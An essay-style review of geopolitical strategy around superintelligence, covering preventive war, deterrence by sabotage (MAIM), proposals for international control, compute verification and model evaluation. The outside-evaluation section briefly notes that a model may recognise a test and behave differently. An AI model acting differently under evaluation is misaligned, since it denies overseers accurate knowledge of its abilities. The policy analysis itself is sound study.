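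The United States and China may also disagree about how much AI matters. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* says that China would monitor American progress, but that many people there doubt language models will lead to superintelligence. Such doubts make an early attack less likely, since few governments would risk a war to stop something they don't expect to happen. But they could also lead China to refuse concessions it would make if it shared the American view of AI's importance.

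### A lead that might never close

AI systems already do much of the engineering behind new AI systems. If they took over all the research, each generation might quickly build a better one, and a lead of a few months could grow until no rival could catch up. Researchers call the result a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one state could get its way on everything indefinitely.

This may never happen. Fearon, who contributed to RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. But rivals could still fear such an advantage even if they weren't sure it was possible.

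Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use the power of advanced AI to destroy their independence. Voters or other countries usually punish a government that breaks its word. But a country that dominated all the others would have little to fear from them, and its own voters might not object to a broken promise that benefited them. An aggressive government could therefore promise restraint and break its word once it was strong enough. Even a sincere promise might not last, since new leaders could take office or the present ones could change their minds once dominance was within reach.

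This is the commitment problem the general's aircraft created, but with much more at stake. A war between nuclear powers could destroy most of what both sides value, so only an enormous shift in power would meet Powell's condition for war. A government that expected to lose its independence permanently might think this shift was large enough.

Patell and Guest think even partial reassurance could help. To fear the worst, a rival has to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use it to destroy the rival's independence. As an invented example, suppose a government gives each of these three claims even odds, assuming the ones before it are true. It then sees a one in eight chance of the worst outcome. If American restraint persuades it to lower the last estimate to one in four, that chance falls to one in sixteen.

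Researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is. According to Patell and Guest, Hendrycks and his coauthors consider one much more likely than Burdette and his colleagues at RAND do. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine which conditions make preventive war more likely and how those conditions apply to AGI.

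Rendall and colleagues give reasons both for and against expecting a state to attack a rival to stop its AI program. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the program, and it is hard to imagine either the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. An AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Most of the reasons for doubt apply while superintelligence is still hypothetical, so the risk of an attack could be low for years and then rise quickly.

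### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a way for states to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

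Under the proposal, each state watches its rivals' AI projects and tells them what it would regard as a threat to its survival. Hendrycks's main example is AI research with no people involved. If a rival goes ahead, the state starts with covert sabotage, such as interfering with a model's training. It can then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and finally wider hostilities. The rival can back down at each stage. Ideally, no state starts such a project, because each expects the others to wreck it.

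The proposal assumes that governments will see superintelligence as a threat to their survival, detect a dangerous project in time, and be able to disable it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that stability requires both sides to have enough visibility and enough capacity for sabotage. It suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may arise by default, and cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program as a precedent.

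#### Finding out in time

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that foreign governments could not monitor the threshold for sabotage well enough. Even developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can make a finished model much more capable by giving it better tools. The original MAIM proposal said that threats of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

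Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that spies already watch foreign AI projects and that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax. They cite projections that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. States could start with espionage and add inspections later. This would avoid the circularity if spies could reliably tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, considers intelligence on such projects too unreliable for this and the threat of sabotage not credible. He proposes mutual restraint instead.

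#### Where the threshold lies

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone would recognize a nuclear attack. AI research has no equally obvious threshold. MIRI warns that a country could automate its research a little at a time, so that no single step would justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need a precise threshold. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is imperfect, because everyone in New York would notice within seconds if an attack cut off the city's electricity, but a laboratory could go from having AI do half its research to nearly all of it without any event that outsiders would notice.

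#### Whether sabotage would work

MIRI also thinks that sabotage would usually only delay a project. Developers who notice tampering can restore an earlier copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In MIRI's experience, American and Chinese teams in tabletop exercises commonly sabotaged each other and continued their own projects more slowly.

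Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the system can be useful even if it doesn't stop every project. Threats could steer a rival away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on protection. If the rival went ahead despite repeated warnings, other states would have good evidence of its intentions. Sabotage therefore seems more useful for gaining time and information than for preventing superintelligence. That time could still be valuable if the states used it to negotiate.

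#### Escalation

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry that if countries learned to protect their projects from spies and hackers, missile strikes would be the only threat left and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states should avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. This would be hard for companies to accept, because criminals also want to steal their models.

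Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that many of these dangers come from the race itself. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could lead to war whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. They think a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might even prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares MAIM with a peaceful world, but it is less convincing against critics who want to move the threshold. MIRI would rather draw the line at making advanced chips or building very large data centers, which other countries can see long before an AI does any research alone. Drawing the line there would delay some of AI's benefits.

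*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND proposal, relies less on detecting a breakthrough. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses against a rival's new weapons. If a sudden lead did less damage, states would have less reason to attack a country for gaining one.

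#### Who may stop a project

Successful sabotage would show that one state could reach another's computers, but not who would win a war or who was entitled to decide whether the project should continue. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can be rightful self-defense because other states can consider a bid for total dominance an act of war. Iskander Rehman and other RAND researchers call threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. If a government thinks it is building a medical research system and its rival thinks the system is a weapon, each will judge its own case, which Locke thought was how small quarrels became wars.

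### Institutions that might have the right to decide

An international body could settle such questions if the major powers accepted its decisions. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers in its note *AGI and World Government* (2026) what would happen if the first project to build AGI gained enough power to govern the world. It thinks this is possible because AGI could quickly lead to superintelligence, and whoever controlled that could disarm other countries and stop them from catching up.

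If this is a serious possibility, the note argues, a government should lead the project, because company boards are not designed to exercise political power. Several governments should share control, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. The note favors a coalition of democracies with fixed, weighted votes, because under one person, one vote, a country could seize control by rapidly creating digital citizens. The arrangement should expire after some years, because people could later design a better one with AI's help. Countries outside the coalition should get major benefits and credible reassurances that the coalition will respect their sovereignty.

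Forethought holds these views weakly and does not claim that the features would be best all things considered. Its case for excluding most countries is partly practical, because a global democracy would require the United States to give up a lot of power. The note also argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people adds far more moral diversity than going from a hundred million to eight billion. That may be true, but a farmer in an excluded country could still object that nobody asked her. The benefits and reassurances would make her exclusion less harmful, but she still would not have consented to the coalition.

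The coalition could probably enforce its rules against most outsiders, especially if it included every country needed to make advanced chips. Enforcing them against its strongest member would be much harder. If the agreement expired after ten years and the United States refused to renegotiate, the other members could refuse to supply parts for new chips, but this would work only while the project still needed those parts. If AI could soon design and build its own factories, the other members would have to use this leverage before that happened. Patell and Guest's doubts about American promises also apply to the reassurances to outsiders.

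In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky calls for an international ban on superintelligence. He argues that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere, so a national ban would not protect even the country that passed it. Stopping one company or researcher would not help either, because others would continue the work. He therefore rejects individual violence as useless, as well as harmful to his cause. He wrote the essay after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

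Yudkowsky thinks force could work only if people can predict it and avoid it by obeying a known rule. Under his proposal, a treaty would gather the specialized chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centers under international supervision. If North Korea stole chips and built a secret data center, he thinks the treaty powers should tell it to shut the center down, and destroy the center with conventional weapons if it refused. He wants them to say so plainly in advance, because wars have started when one government misread another's warnings.

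Predictability makes force easier to avoid, but as Yudkowsky acknowledges, it does not make the rule just. Readers of the essay disagreed about how force relates to legitimacy. One asked whether the British Crown lost its legitimacy in America as soon as a successful rebellion became possible. If it did, fighting would be the way to find out. Another answered that the colonists had claimed specific rights under English law, and that the first view would leave precedents such as respect for property without a basis. The second reader has the better argument, because on the first view an AI treaty would lose its authority once some country became strong enough to break it.

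North Korea is also the easier case for enforcement, because Yudkowsky assumes that the United States and China already agree. If one of them broke the treaty, the other would have to consider bombing a nuclear power of similar strength. The treaty would then depend on both governments fearing superintelligence more than they feared falling behind. Yudkowsky points out that countries slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without creating a world dictatorship. But a ban on superintelligence would have to bind the strongest countries from the start, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require the five recognized nuclear powers to disarm at once. That treaty also did not stop North Korea from getting the bomb.

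### What could replace a fight

#### Verification of computing power

Large AI models need enormous numbers of chips, which use so much electricity and give off so much heat that a country cannot easily hide them underground. Inspectors could count the chips, confirm where they are, and check that large training runs take place only in approved data centers. This would show roughly how much AI a country could train and run. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are optimistic about verification because they think outsiders could distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI.

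A count of chips would not show what the researchers had discovered or how well they used the chips. Inspections would also expose some of what each side wants to protect. A complete list of data centers would reassure a rival that no secret project existed, but the rival could also use it to choose targets for air strikes.

The value of inspections could also decline during a long pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between a leading country and one six months behind it. Both stop improving their AI but keep accumulating computing power, which doubles every six months. At the start, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader. After two years it would need only 5.74 months, because it would have many more chips. In the example, once this time falls below 6.89 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs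 more than the agreement is worth.

| Conditions in Gan's example | How long both sides would have reason to keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 18.9 months |
| Both sides also carry out verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They would have no reason to start |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show why a five-year pause would need more than one good round of inspections. Gan applies the model to a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and pause from 2035 to 2040. The two countries currently have no system of mutual inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja said in September 2025 that work on ways to check chip locations and inspect data centers was early but promising.

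#### Outside evaluation

Evaluators who test a model directly can learn things that a count of chips doesn't show, such as whether the model can break into a bank's network. A successful test shows that the model has the ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because the evaluators may not have given the model the right tools, or the model may have recognized the test and behaved differently. Direct testing also reveals nothing about a model that a government keeps from evaluators.

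Some outside evaluation already takes place. Rendall and colleagues cite an independent investigation that METR, an American evaluation group, published in August 2026 after a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The European Commission can also evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act. But neither arrangement lets Washington or Beijing test the other's secret military models. To do so, they would need an evaluator that both trusted with the models, and they would have to agree on which results it could report.

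#### Staged disclosure

A government could reveal an ability in stages. It might first announce that its AI had found serious flaws in widely used software, then show a few of them to a trusted third party, and publish the details after engineers had fixed them. If it knew of thousands of flaws, it would lose little by revealing three. This would prove that it could find such flaws but not how many more it knew of, so a rival might still underestimate it or suspect a bluff.

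Companies already do something similar with their own governments, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their cryptography findings. A Chinese official who reads the companies' public statement learns that the weaknesses exist, but not whether American agencies could use them to read China's messages.
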